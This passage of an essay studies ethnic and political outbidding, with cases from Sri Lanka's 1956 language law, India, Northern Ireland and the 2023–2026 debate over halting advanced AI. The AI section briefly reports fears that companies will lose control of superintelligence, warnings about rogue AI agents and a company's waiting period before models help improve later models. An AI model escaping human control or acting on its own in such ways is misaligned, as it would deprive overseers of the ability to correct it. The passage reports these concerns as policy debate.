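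None of this applies to a country where losers keep their freedom and can run for office again. American politicians dropped "defund the police" when it became a liability, whereas Desmoulins was executed for trying to change his position. The Terror is therefore weak evidence of what will follow from a demand for single-payer health insurance or open borders, though extreme demands can still do harm in a stable democracy.

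Reason draws one parallel with American fights over the Supreme Court, where each party excuses its next breach of the rules by citing the other's last one. The Girondins and Montagnards did much the same with deputies' immunity. American parties have a stronger reason to stop, because each expects to need the rules again after it loses an election.

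## Sri Lanka's language law: parties competing to be more extreme

In Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, party competition turned a shared promise of equal status for two languages into a law that recognised only one. French revolutionaries had competed to be more extreme in a legislature that armed crowds could surround, and the losers often died, but Ceylon had free elections. Everyone could vote from 1931, independence from Britain came peacefully in 1948, and governments left office when they lost.

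### The agreement on two languages

Nearly 70% of the population were Sinhalese, mostly Buddhists who spoke Sinhala. Tamils, mostly Hindus, made up a little under a quarter. About half belonged to long-settled communities, mainly in the north and east. The rest were descended from labourers the British had brought from India to work on tea estates.

English remained the official language after independence, although only about one person in ten understood it. Even police complaints and court cases were in English, according to the Global Centre for Pluralism's *Majoritarian Politics in Sri Lanka* (2017), by the political scientist Neil DeVotta. Sinhalese and Tamils campaigned together to replace English with both Sinhala and Tamil. In 1944 J. R. Jayewardene, a future president, proposed making Sinhala the official language, and the colonial legislature added Tamil before passing his motion.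 Solomon Bandaranaike, another rising politician, said that it would be "ungenerous" not to recognise Tamil. Every party still supported equal status for the two languages at the 1952 election, according to DeVotta's *From ethnic outbidding to ethnic conflict* (2005).

The agreement was fragile for two reasons. Tamils held a third of civil service posts in 1946, partly because they had taken up English education early, so Sinhalese voters could expect to gain jobs if the state switched to Sinhala. Tamils also had little power to resist. The constitution protected minorities only weakly, and within a year of independence the government denied citizenship to the estate Tamils, who had voted heavily against the ruling United National Party (UNP). This left Sinhalese politicians with fewer Tamil votes to lose.

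### How both parties came to promise "Sinhala only"

Bandaranaike left the UNP when he realised he would not become its leader, and founded the Sri Lanka Freedom Party. In the 1956 election he promised to make Sinhala the only official language within 24 hours.

Bandaranaike blamed the UNP for starting the quarrel. In speeches printed in *The Official Language and the Reasonable Use of Tamil* (1961), he recalled that the UNP prime minister, John Kotelawala, had gone to the Tamil city of Jaffna in 1954 and offered to write equal status for Tamil and Sinhala into the constitution. This alarmed many Sinhalese, who feared that Tamil, with millions of speakers in India and a larger literature, would gradually displace Sinhala, which had only a few million speakers anywhere. Buddhist monks, village teachers and practitioners of traditional medicine organised against equal status. Bandaranaike presented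 himself as responding to this fear, but also encouraged it by warning that Sinhala might disappear from the island within 25 years. He told an interviewer that no other issue excited people as much.

Kotelawala was still promising equal status in June 1955. Shortly before the election, his party, the UNP, adopted Sinhala only at a conference in Kelaniya, and he began saying he wanted it to last "as long as the sun and moon". The UNP's stated policy now went further than its rival's. Bandaranaike pointed out that his party promised to allow the "reasonable use" of Tamil, whereas the Kelaniya resolution gave the minority no assurances.

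The UNP won only eight of the 95 elected seats, and Bandaranaike's coalition won 51. Voters had other complaints about the UNP, which had governed since independence, and the monks had campaigned hard against it. But copying its rival worked no better for the UNP than copying the radical right later did for the European parties that tried it. The Country Studies account of the election says people came to see the UNP's change of position as shameless.

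In 1952 any party could safely support equal status for Sinhala and Tamil, but by 1956 neither main party thought it could do so and win. The Overton window had moved a long way, but the extreme demand had replaced the moderate one rather than making it look reasonable by contrast.

### The Act of 1956

The law was very short. Its central provision declares that Sinhala "shall be the one official language of Ceylon" (LawNet, *Official Language Act, No. 33 of 1956*, 1956). Officials could keep using other languages until the end of 1960 where an immediate change was impracticable. The House of Representatives approved the bill at its second reading by 66 votes to 29.

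Bandaranaike considered clauses protecting the use of Tamil in local government, public employment and correspondence, but left them out. He told the House that the details could take years to settle, and that a general phrase such as "due recognition" would be too vague for the courts. DeVotta gives more weight to pressure from Buddhist monks and nationalists, who opposed even small concessions. That pressure probably mattered more than the drafting difficulties, because in August 1958 the House passed a law on much the same subjects after a single day's debate.

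Tamils protested peacefully outside parliament while it considered the bill, and Sinhalese mobs attacked them. Riots spread, and at least 150 people died, by the estimate DeVotta cites. Colvin R. de Silva, a Sinhalese Marxist who wanted equal status for the two languages, warned the House that "two torn little bleeding states" might arise out of one.

### Ethnic outbidding

Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle set out a general theory of such contests in *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972), and Donald Horowitz developed it in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985). Politicians from different ethnic groups often cooperate to win independence, and keep their coalition together by staying vague about what divides them. Bandaranaike closely fits the theory's description of a politician with poor prospects inside the coalition, who can do better by raising one of those divisive questions and offering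 his own group a clear answer.

If people are willing to vote for parties from the other group, a party that becomes too extreme loses votes in the middle. Otherwise, a party can ignore the other group and worry only about rivals on its own side.

Suppose language policies lie on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is equal status for Sinhala and Tamil, and 100 is Sinhala with no official use of Tamil. Each of a hundred voters has an ideal policy on this scale.

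| Ideal policy | 20 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority voters | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority voters | 0 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 15 |

Two parties from the majority compete. Party A proposes 60 and party B proposes 80. If everyone votes for whichever is closer, A wins by 60 votes to 40, because all 25 minority voters prefer it. B has to move towards A's position of 60, the median for the whole country.

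Now suppose the minority votes only for its own party. A's total falls to 35 while B still has 40, so A has to move towards 80, the median for the majority group. A moves even though nobody's opinion about language has changed, because the minority's votes no longer restrain the two parties that can win.

If voters choose the nearest party and keep their opinions, the contest should stop at 80, because a party that moved to 100 would win only the 15 voters there. The parties might go further if hardliners refused to vote for anyone who compromises, or if monks and activists withdrew help that a party needs. The campaign might also change what voters want, for instance through warnings that a language is about to die out. If it persuaded 23 of the 25 voters at 80 to move to 100, the majority group's median would also be 100.

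Party A could also stay at 60 and form a government with the minority's party after the election. If seats were proportional to votes, the two parties would together have 60 of the 100 seats. Ceylon's electoral system made such a coalition less necessary. The constituencies were drawn so that Sinhalese would be the majority in about 75 of the 95, and a party could govern without a single Tamil vote.

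### The pact of 1957

After he won, Bandaranaike tried to move back towards the middle. The Federal Party, which represented most Tamils in the north and east, had demanded a federal constitution and equal status for Sinhala and Tamil, and had threatened a campaign of non-violent protest. In July 1957 Bandaranaike reached an agreement with its leader, S. J. V. Chelvanayakam.

The text in SATP's *Bandaranayake Chelvanayakam Pact* shows what each side gave up. Bandaranaike refused to discuss a federal constitution or anything that would cancel the 1956 Act, but he agreed to recognise Tamil as the language of a national minority and to let officials in the Northern and Eastern provinces work in it. Elected regional councils would take over some powers, including control over settling Sinhalese farmers in Tamil areas. The Federal Party called off its protests, though it still believed in equal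 status for Tamil. The Spectator (1957) thought the compromise statesmanlike if the reported terms were accurate.

In the numerical example, a government that offers a compromise at 70 loses to an opposition at 80 by 35 votes to 40, whichever party governs. The UNP had defended equal status two years earlier, but now it attacked a much smaller concession. Its leader, Dudley Senanayake, called the pact an act of treachery and said he would give his life to stop it. Jayewardene led a protest march towards Kandy, though by DeVotta's account he had warned in 1956 that excluding Tamil speakers from public jobs would "sow the seeds of a civil war".

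Chelvanayakam, too, faced rivals on his own side who took a harder line. G. G. Ponnambalam, who led a rival Tamil party, compared the pact's terms to apartheid, and another Tamil politician called its supporters cowards. These attacks made it harder for Chelvanayakam to offer more, and gave Sinhalese opponents evidence that Tamils would never be satisfied.

In March 1958 state-owned buses with a Sinhala letter on their number plates reached the Tamil areas. Tamils painted over the letter, and Sinhalese crowds elsewhere painted over Tamil shop signs. On 9 April monks gathered outside the prime minister's house and demanded that he give up the pact, and he tore up a copy in front of them.

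The worst violence came in late May 1958, six weeks after Bandaranaike gave way and abandoned the pact, according to *State of Emergency* (1958), his speech to parliament that June. A train was derailed near Batticaloa on 23 May, killing three people, and within days there were attacks across the island. Bandaranaike declared a state of emergency on 27 May. Between 300 and 400 Tamils died, according to the figures DeVotta uses, and some Sinhalese living in Tamil areas were also killed or expelled. Bandaranaike blamed extremists on both sides and said that a UNP government would have made things ten times worse.

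That August he passed a law allowing "reasonable use" of Tamil, but a monk assassinated him in 1959, and the government led by his widow, Sirimavo Bandaranaike, did not issue the regulations needed to apply it. In 1965 Senanayake needed support for a stable government, so he signed a pact with Chelvanayakam promising administration in Tamil in the north and east, as SATP's *Senanayake––Chelavanayakam Pact* records. This time the Freedom Party accused the UNP of betraying the Sinhalese, the Marxist parties that had once defended equal status joined in, and Senanayake's government backed down.

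This reversal is the best evidence for the theory. If the leaders had been following their convictions, they would be unlikely to have switched positions each time they moved between government and opposition. The Global Centre for Pluralism concludes that most of them wanted power and were not racists.

### From the language law to the civil war

The war between the government and Tamil separatists began in 1983, 27 years after the language law, so the law can have been only one of its causes. Tamils developed many other grievances in between. Sirimavo Bandaranaike's governments extended the Sinhala-only rule to courts in Tamil areas, stationed the army in the north after peaceful protests, and set higher university entrance marks for Tamil students. A new constitution in 1972 gave Buddhism the "foremost place".

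DeVotta reports that the Tamil share of the armed forces also fell, from 40% in 1956 to 1% in 1970, and that their share of the clerical service fell from 50% to 5%. Such steep falls in 14 years would be surprising without mass dismissals, so some of the 1970 figures may describe new recruits rather than all staff. Either way, young Tamils had much less chance of a government career than their fathers had.

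By the mid-1970s mainstream Tamil politicians were calling for a separate state, though there were still only a few dozen armed separatists at the end of the decade. In July 1983 one of their groups, the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, killed 13 soldiers. Sinhalese mobs, some with help from politicians and soldiers, then killed between 400 and 2,000 Tamils. Thousands of Tamils joined the rebels. The war lasted until 2009 and killed more than 100,000 people.

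David Laitin, another political scientist, argued in 2000 that the language policy did not drive the demand for a separate state. DeVotta disagrees, but concedes that the Act had little immediate effect. He thinks it mattered because it began a series of discriminatory policies and showed Tamils that no state institution would treat them fairly. His account seems more convincing, but it does not mean that war was inevitable in 1956, since a government that had kept either pact might have avoided it.

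Other causes had little to do with competition between Sinhalese parties. British rule had left jobs unequally distributed. Some Sinhalese businessmen supported the 1983 rioters because they wanted to destroy Tamil competitors, who had gained from the opening of markets after 1977. India trained and armed Tamil rebels. The Tigers murdered Tamil rivals and would accept nothing short of a separate state, while the government never seriously offered self-rule.

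Tamil became an official language in 1987, but the fighting continued for another 22 years. A concession that might have satisfied most Tamils in 1956 was no longer enough. In *The history debate*, Gunasekara (2025) writes that almost everyone in Sri Lanka now regards the Sinhala-only policy as a serious mistake, though she still finds the minority view in a school history textbook.

### Why India's parties had more reason to compromise

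India faced a similar question about Hindi, which was due to become the central government's sole official language in 1965. After deadly protests in the Tamil-speaking south, the government kept English as well. Hindi speakers made up less than half of the population, so a national party could not safely ignore speakers of other languages.

Drawing on India, Kanchan Chandra argued in 2005 that outbidding can reverse when institutions encourage parties to appeal to several ethnic identities. Theories of outbidding assume that each voter has only one, but an Indian voter may belong to a religion, a caste, a language group and a region. India reserves some public jobs for disadvantaged castes and has drawn many state borders around languages, so politicians have reasons to appeal to caste and region as well as religion.

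Suppose that, in the earlier example, 30 majority voters and 10 minority voters belong to the same group of poor farming castes. A party that campaigns for those castes could win 40 votes, as many as party B won by promising 80. If it attacked the minority's language, it would risk losing 10 of those votes.

Chandra concluded that ethnic parties can sustain democracy if institutions keep more than one identity politically useful. Her evidence from India predates 2014, when the Hindu nationalist BJP won a parliamentary majority on its own, so the country is now a less reassuring example. Parties have a reason to moderate when voters have several identities, but a large enough party can still try to unite the majority around one.

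### How Northern Ireland's hardliners came to share power

In Northern Ireland, most Protestants want to remain in the United Kingdom and most Catholics favour joining the Republic of Ireland. Few vote for parties from the other side. The 1998 peace agreement required the two sides to govern together. According to *The evolution of party policy and cleavage voting under power-sharing in Northern Ireland*, some researchers expected this to increase outbidding, in which parties on the same side compete to be more extreme.

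At first they seemed right. In the 2003 election the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which had opposed the agreement, overtook the more moderate Ulster Unionists. Sinn Féin, which had close links to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), overtook the moderate nationalists. But both winners then softened their positions. The IRA gave up its weapons in 2005, Sinn Féin accepted the police in 2007, and that May the DUP's leader, Ian Paisley, took office beside Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander.

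Paul Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and Brendan O'Leary explained this in *Extremist Outbidding in Ethnic Party Systems Is Not Inevitable* (2009). They called the DUP and Sinn Féin "ethnic tribune" parties, meaning that voters chose them as the strongest defenders of their group's interests. Voters who wanted a tough negotiator did not necessarily want a more extreme policy, so the parties could moderate their positions without losing these voters.

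Power-sharing can make voting for a more extreme party sensible even for a moderate. Suppose policy ends up halfway between the two sides' leading parties, and the other side's party is at 20. A voter whose ideal is 60 gets 40 by electing a party at 60, but gets 60 by electing a party at 100. In Ceylon, the winner could carry out its whole programme, so the same voter would have got 100 by electing a party at 100.

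Northern Ireland's power-sharing rules helped stop parties competing to be more extreme by requiring them to cooperate in order to govern. The first minister and deputy first minister come from different sides, and neither can serve without the other. Most other ministries go to parties in proportion to their seats, so a large party that stays out loses its posts to rivals. By 2007 the DUP and Sinn Féin had also beaten their main competitors and had less to fear from being called traitors. The British and Irish governments also pressed both parties to agree, and the IRA had already stopped fighting. Sri Lanka's Tamils had no guaranteed place in government, and the pacts they signed depended on prime ministers who could lose office for honouring them.

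Moderation has not ended voting by community. The study of party policy found that people's views on economic and social issues still had little to do with how they voted. The shared government has also collapsed several times, most recently in 2022, when the DUP refused to take part because of trade rules agreed after Brexit. The government returned in February 2024. Five months later Jim Allister, who leads a smaller and more hardline unionist party, won the parliamentary seat that Paisley and then his son had held since 1970.

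## Calls to halt advanced AI: a dispute still open

Campaigners who want governments to halt the most powerful AI have argued for years about whether their demand helps or hurts milder rules, often using the term Overton window. They fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and lose control of it. Nobody yet knows what governments will do, so the case can't show which strategy works. But the campaigners have explained their reasons in unusual detail.

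### The demands and the milder rules

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a campaign group called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, in TIME magazine, he demanded an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated the ban. People laughed when a reporter raised the article at a White House briefing.

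The largest demands since then have been about superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

| Date | Demand for a halt | Milder measures at about the same time |
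|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A six-month pause (open letter); a worldwide ban on large training runs (Yudkowsky) | Voluntary promises by companies in July; an order from President Biden in October making developers report on their most powerful models |
| October 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public wants it (Future of Life Institute) | A Californian law, SB 53, making large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
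| September 2026 | The Sanders-Casar bill | Slower development, independent audits and international rules, proposed by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic |

The milder measures have become much stricter. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei that development should slow, as did Elon Musk, who had already signed the 2023 letter. On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation, summarised in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). They include mandatory testing, outside evaluators with roughly the access of employees, and a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. The government could also block a model's release, or even its training.

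Few people in 2023 would have called that a moderate proposal. It does not have much support yet, though. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts and lawmakers think the proposals would still allow dangerous progress. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the details. Anthropic already makes each new model wait 14 days before it helps to improve later ones, so a legal waiting period might burden Anthropic less than its rivals.

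### Small wins or large demands

In 2024, people who work on AI policy debated these tactics on the forum LessWrong. The person who started the debate thought that colleagues relied too much on the image of a window. Nobody closes a window by accident while trying to open it, so the image makes it easy to forget that a radical proposal can discredit its supporters and their allies. Policymakers are busy and often judge an idea quickly by whether its supporters seem credible and whether other people agree.

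The alternative was for campaigners to win a small reform that would be hard to reverse, which would make the next one look smaller. Biden's order seemed a good example because it gave a government office the job and the legal authority to collect information about powerful models. A later government could expand that office rather than create one.

One weakness of this approach is that reforms don't always last. Suppose demanding the full policy now has a 2% chance of success, while a small reform has a 50% chance of passing. If the reform is still in force a few years later, the full policy then has a 10% chance. If the reform survives with probability r, the gradual route succeeds with probability 0.5 × r × 0.1, which exceeds 2% only if r is above 40%. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, because Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A law would have been harder to undo.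 The gradual route also fails if superintelligence arrives before the second attempt, and the person who proposed the ratchet accepted that an immediate long shot would then make more sense.

A participant with long experience in Washington replied that Congress now passes few laws and that these tend to be very large, which favours large requests. Another participant had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. They complained about visitors who were uninformed, wasted their time or did not understand how a bill becomes law, but none complained about radical ideas.

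This is useful evidence against the claim that radical ideas alone ruin a meeting. But the policymakers had agreed to talk to someone worried about AI, and politeness may have kept them from calling the ideas too radical. What annoys them in meetings may also have little to do with how they vote.

The same participant thought that several alarming public statements had helped, including the 2023 letter, a one-sentence warning about extinction signed by many leading researchers, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to speak about the dangers, and even Yudkowsky's article. The advocate of small wins agreed about most of these but not about Yudkowsky's article, having often heard people cite "bombing datacenters" to show that those who fear AI want crazy things. Occasionally, though, the article seemed to make a less radical idea sound more reasonable.

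Most of these examples can't show whether an extreme demand helps a moderate one. Hinton's warning could raise support for many kinds of rules by persuading people that AI is dangerous, which is the kind of persuasion Overton had in mind. Yudkowsky's article also made a specific demand, so people could compare other policies with that demand or blame other campaigners for it.

### Speaking plainly

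Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025) that people should say what they actually believe about AI, "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. He thinks listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so they are more likely to take seriously the idea that AI could kill everyone if the speaker treats it as an obvious danger instead of seeming ashamed to believe it. Many policy specialists prefer to talk about AI helping terrorists to make biological weapons, even when their main fear is losing control of AI. Soares thinks this wastes opportunities and can make the speaker seem evasive.

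Part of the dispute concerns SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. Soares had wanted a bill that openly addressed the threat of extinction, and recalled thinking that this would make it less likely to pass but better for public debate. A critic answered that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares said that elected officials had been surprisingly receptive even before the most striking advances. But those officials had agreed to hear him, and may have been more open to the idea than their colleagues.

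Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, defends working as a moderate in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He mostly tries to persuade AI companies to adopt cheap precautions. Their staff know the subject well enough to notice weak arguments, and he can see whether they do what he asks. Campaigners for a halt speak mainly to people who know less about AI, and rarely find out what effect a speech had. Shlegeris accepts that working with companies can make moderates too friendly to them, and he doesn't claim his argument proves the moderates' strategy right.

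Yudkowsky replied that moderates tend to believe whatever sounds reasonable to their friends. He cited a forecast of human-level AI by around 2050 that moderates had regarded well a few years earlier. Another reader observed that Yudkowsky was criticising moderate beliefs, while Shlegeris was defending moderate strategies. A person can think that AI will probably kill everyone and still ask a company for better monitoring. Shlegeris's point about feedback is more relevant here, because campaigners who seldom learn how their audience reacted will struggle to tell whether they are causing a backlash.

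### When a new moderate position weakens an old one

Simon Lermen describes an opposite danger in *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*. Someone who wants to defeat a proposal can introduce a milder one, which makes the original look like the radical fringe. In his example, explorers are looking for treasure in a cave when rocks begin to fall. Some want to go deeper and some want to leave. A third group suggests helmets and a slower descent, and dismisses those who want to leave as "cave doomers". A large rock then falls, which might have persuaded everyone to turn back, but the reckless explorers only put on helmets.

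Lermen's effect can occur even if no one sees leaving as more extreme than before. Suppose AI policy is placed on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a halt), and 30 voters have an ideal policy of 10, 45 have an ideal of 60 and 25 have an ideal of 100. Each votes for the option nearest their ideal. If the only options are 0 and 100, the halt wins by 70 votes to 30. If safety rules at 40 are added as a third option, the 45 voters in the middle switch to them, leaving the halt with 25 votes.

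Under the range principle, adding an option at 40 does not change how extreme people judge 100 to be, because the ends of the range stay the same. The halt loses support because many of its voters already preferred something milder. It may lose more if people also like middle options because they are easy to defend.

Whether those voters are mistaken depends on the kind of danger AI poses. Helmets are a sensible compromise if the danger is a few loose stones, but useless if the roof is about to collapse. The voters can't learn which is true by comparing how strict the policies are. Yudkowsky thinks AI is like the collapsing roof, so he could see popular testing rules as a defeat. Someone who expects testing to prevent most disasters would see the same rules as a success.

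Both descriptions fit the events of late 2026. Amodei's principles look moderate next to the Sanders-Casar bill, as the contrast effect would predict. But they also give politicians worried about AI something to support other than a halt. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*. He welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation urgently needed practical solutions.

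The Alliance for Secure AI, a more moderate group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but said a "more measured approach" was necessary. In the Austrian flank experiment, a moderate climate group gained from a radical one only when it kept its distance, so the Alliance may benefit from keeping its distance too, though doing so does not help the ban.

### Whether anyone can predict the effects

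A later essay on LessWrong rejects attempts to steer the Overton window. Its author accepts that the window exists and moves, but doubts that campaigners understand it well enough to choose their words by it. They would have to predict how journalists will report a statement, how opponents will twist it, how allies will respond to the opponents, and what neutral people will conclude from the quarrel, all while others try to manipulate the same debate. The author also thinks that campaigners overrate their chances because they hear mostly about the successes.

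The criticism applies to understating a view as well as exaggerating it. For years, many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, worried about extinction but spoke publicly about milder or more technical problems because they expected blunt warnings to sound alarmist. Then the technology itself caused a sudden rise in public interest in AI, and people outside the movement began to talk about extinction without having been prepared by milder messages. The author thinks this caution had left the movement less ready to make its own case. People who kept quiet for strategic reasons were relying on a forecast of public opinion as much as people who exaggerate do.

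The author admits that this account is itself a story told after the event, and concedes that most of the quiet work to build credibility seems to have helped. The author also accepts that strategic wording can succeed when the audience is well defined, the chain of effects is short and feedback is quick. Those conditions hold for a lobbyist negotiating one clause with one senator, but not for someone writing for the whole country.

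Even if the effects are hard to predict, a good guess could be useful. Suppose a misleading statement will move policy, doing either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, and the campaigner has a 60% chance of guessing which. The expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 units. If the lost trust does more than 2 units of harm, the campaigner should not make the statement. At 50% the expected gain is zero, so the campaigner should not make the statement if it loses any trust.

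The argument gives Yudkowsky no reason to moderate his demand, because he sincerely wants a worldwide halt. It counts equally against a campaigner who wants only mandatory testing but demands a halt to make testing look mild, and one who wants a halt but asks only for testing. The author usually advises saying what you think is true. You can still decline to discuss a subject, and the author thinks it was reasonable to advise someone with startling views to stay away from a meeting with policymakers.

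One reader objected that strategy is hard to tell from sincerity. People who shouted "defund the police" may have meant it, and critics of the demand were quick to call it a tactic. The essay's rule is therefore more useful for deciding what to say yourself than for judging others.

### Public support for moderate rules

Large majorities supported moderate rules after more than three years of calls for a halt. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released a week after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, found that 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

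So radical demands have not made moderate rules unpopular, but it is much harder to show whether those demands raised or lowered support for such rules. In a 2024 Pew survey cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 58% said the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI, and 21% said it had gone too far. These figures can't be compared with Quinnipiac's 86% because the questions differ. Measuring a change in support requires asking the same question over time, but the repeated questions in these polls measure people's mood more than their support for rules.

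Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about 11 points more than in April 2025. By late September, the figure was 53%. Between those polls, the heads of the largest AI companies had called for a slowdown and Sanders had proposed his ban, evidently without causing a surge of alarm or a backlash on this question. Another measure has moved even less. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, much the same as in 2023.

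Polls differ on how far a halt is from public opinion. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. If both polls are right and opinion did not change between them, more than two-thirds of those who chose slowing down would also accept a pause if they had no milder option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found, as Lermen would expect, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

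A pause may therefore be fairly popular with the public while remaining extreme in Congress. Wilkinson's exception for popular demands might apply, but Medicare for All also polled well until people heard the arguments against it. Opponents of a halt already have such an argument. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that when Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in November, the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak said a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Governments can test a company's models without watching everyone's computers, but voters might still turn against testing if they see it as the first step to a ban, as in the slippery-slope calculation for health reform.

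In the June 2026 poll in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative they were offered. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it had an interest in the result. But if the finding is right, moderate rules do not need a more radical proposal beside them to win in a poll. An extreme alternative might still have changed the size of the majority.

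### Laws, events and better AI

The legislative record shows no steady movement in either direction. After the radical calls of 2023, Biden issued his order, and the European Union passed its AI Act the following year. The European Commission had proposed that law in 2021, so the 2023 letter did not prompt it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order a few months later. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, and that September Newsom signed SB 53.

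The two Californian bills look like a success for asking for more than you expect to get. State senator Scott Wiener proposed both, and the second was milder. This is closer to the door-in-the-face technique, in which the person making the request visibly backs down, than to contrast with someone else's radical demand. But after the veto Newsom also asked experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report, so he may simply have thought the new bill was better.

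AI changed greatly during these years. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from hardly producing a sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. People who saw this, or feared for their jobs, had reason to want regulation without Yudkowsky's influence. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI acting on its own, which is the main concern of campaigners for a halt.

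The demands also coincided with other events. Amodei published his call for a slowdown days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, and Quinnipiac's September poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents. Such warnings could have raised support for both a halt and moderate rules. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), a congresswoman asks how many more engineers and scientists at leading AI companies must warn of catastrophe before Congress regulates them. She relied on the experts' authority and did not need to contrast regulation with a more extreme policy.

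Federal AI legislation has largely stalled under Trump, who told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Sanders wants the ban to become an election issue, and *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying that candidates have "got to start talking about it now". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thought that some Republicans might now work with them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes even for mandatory testing.
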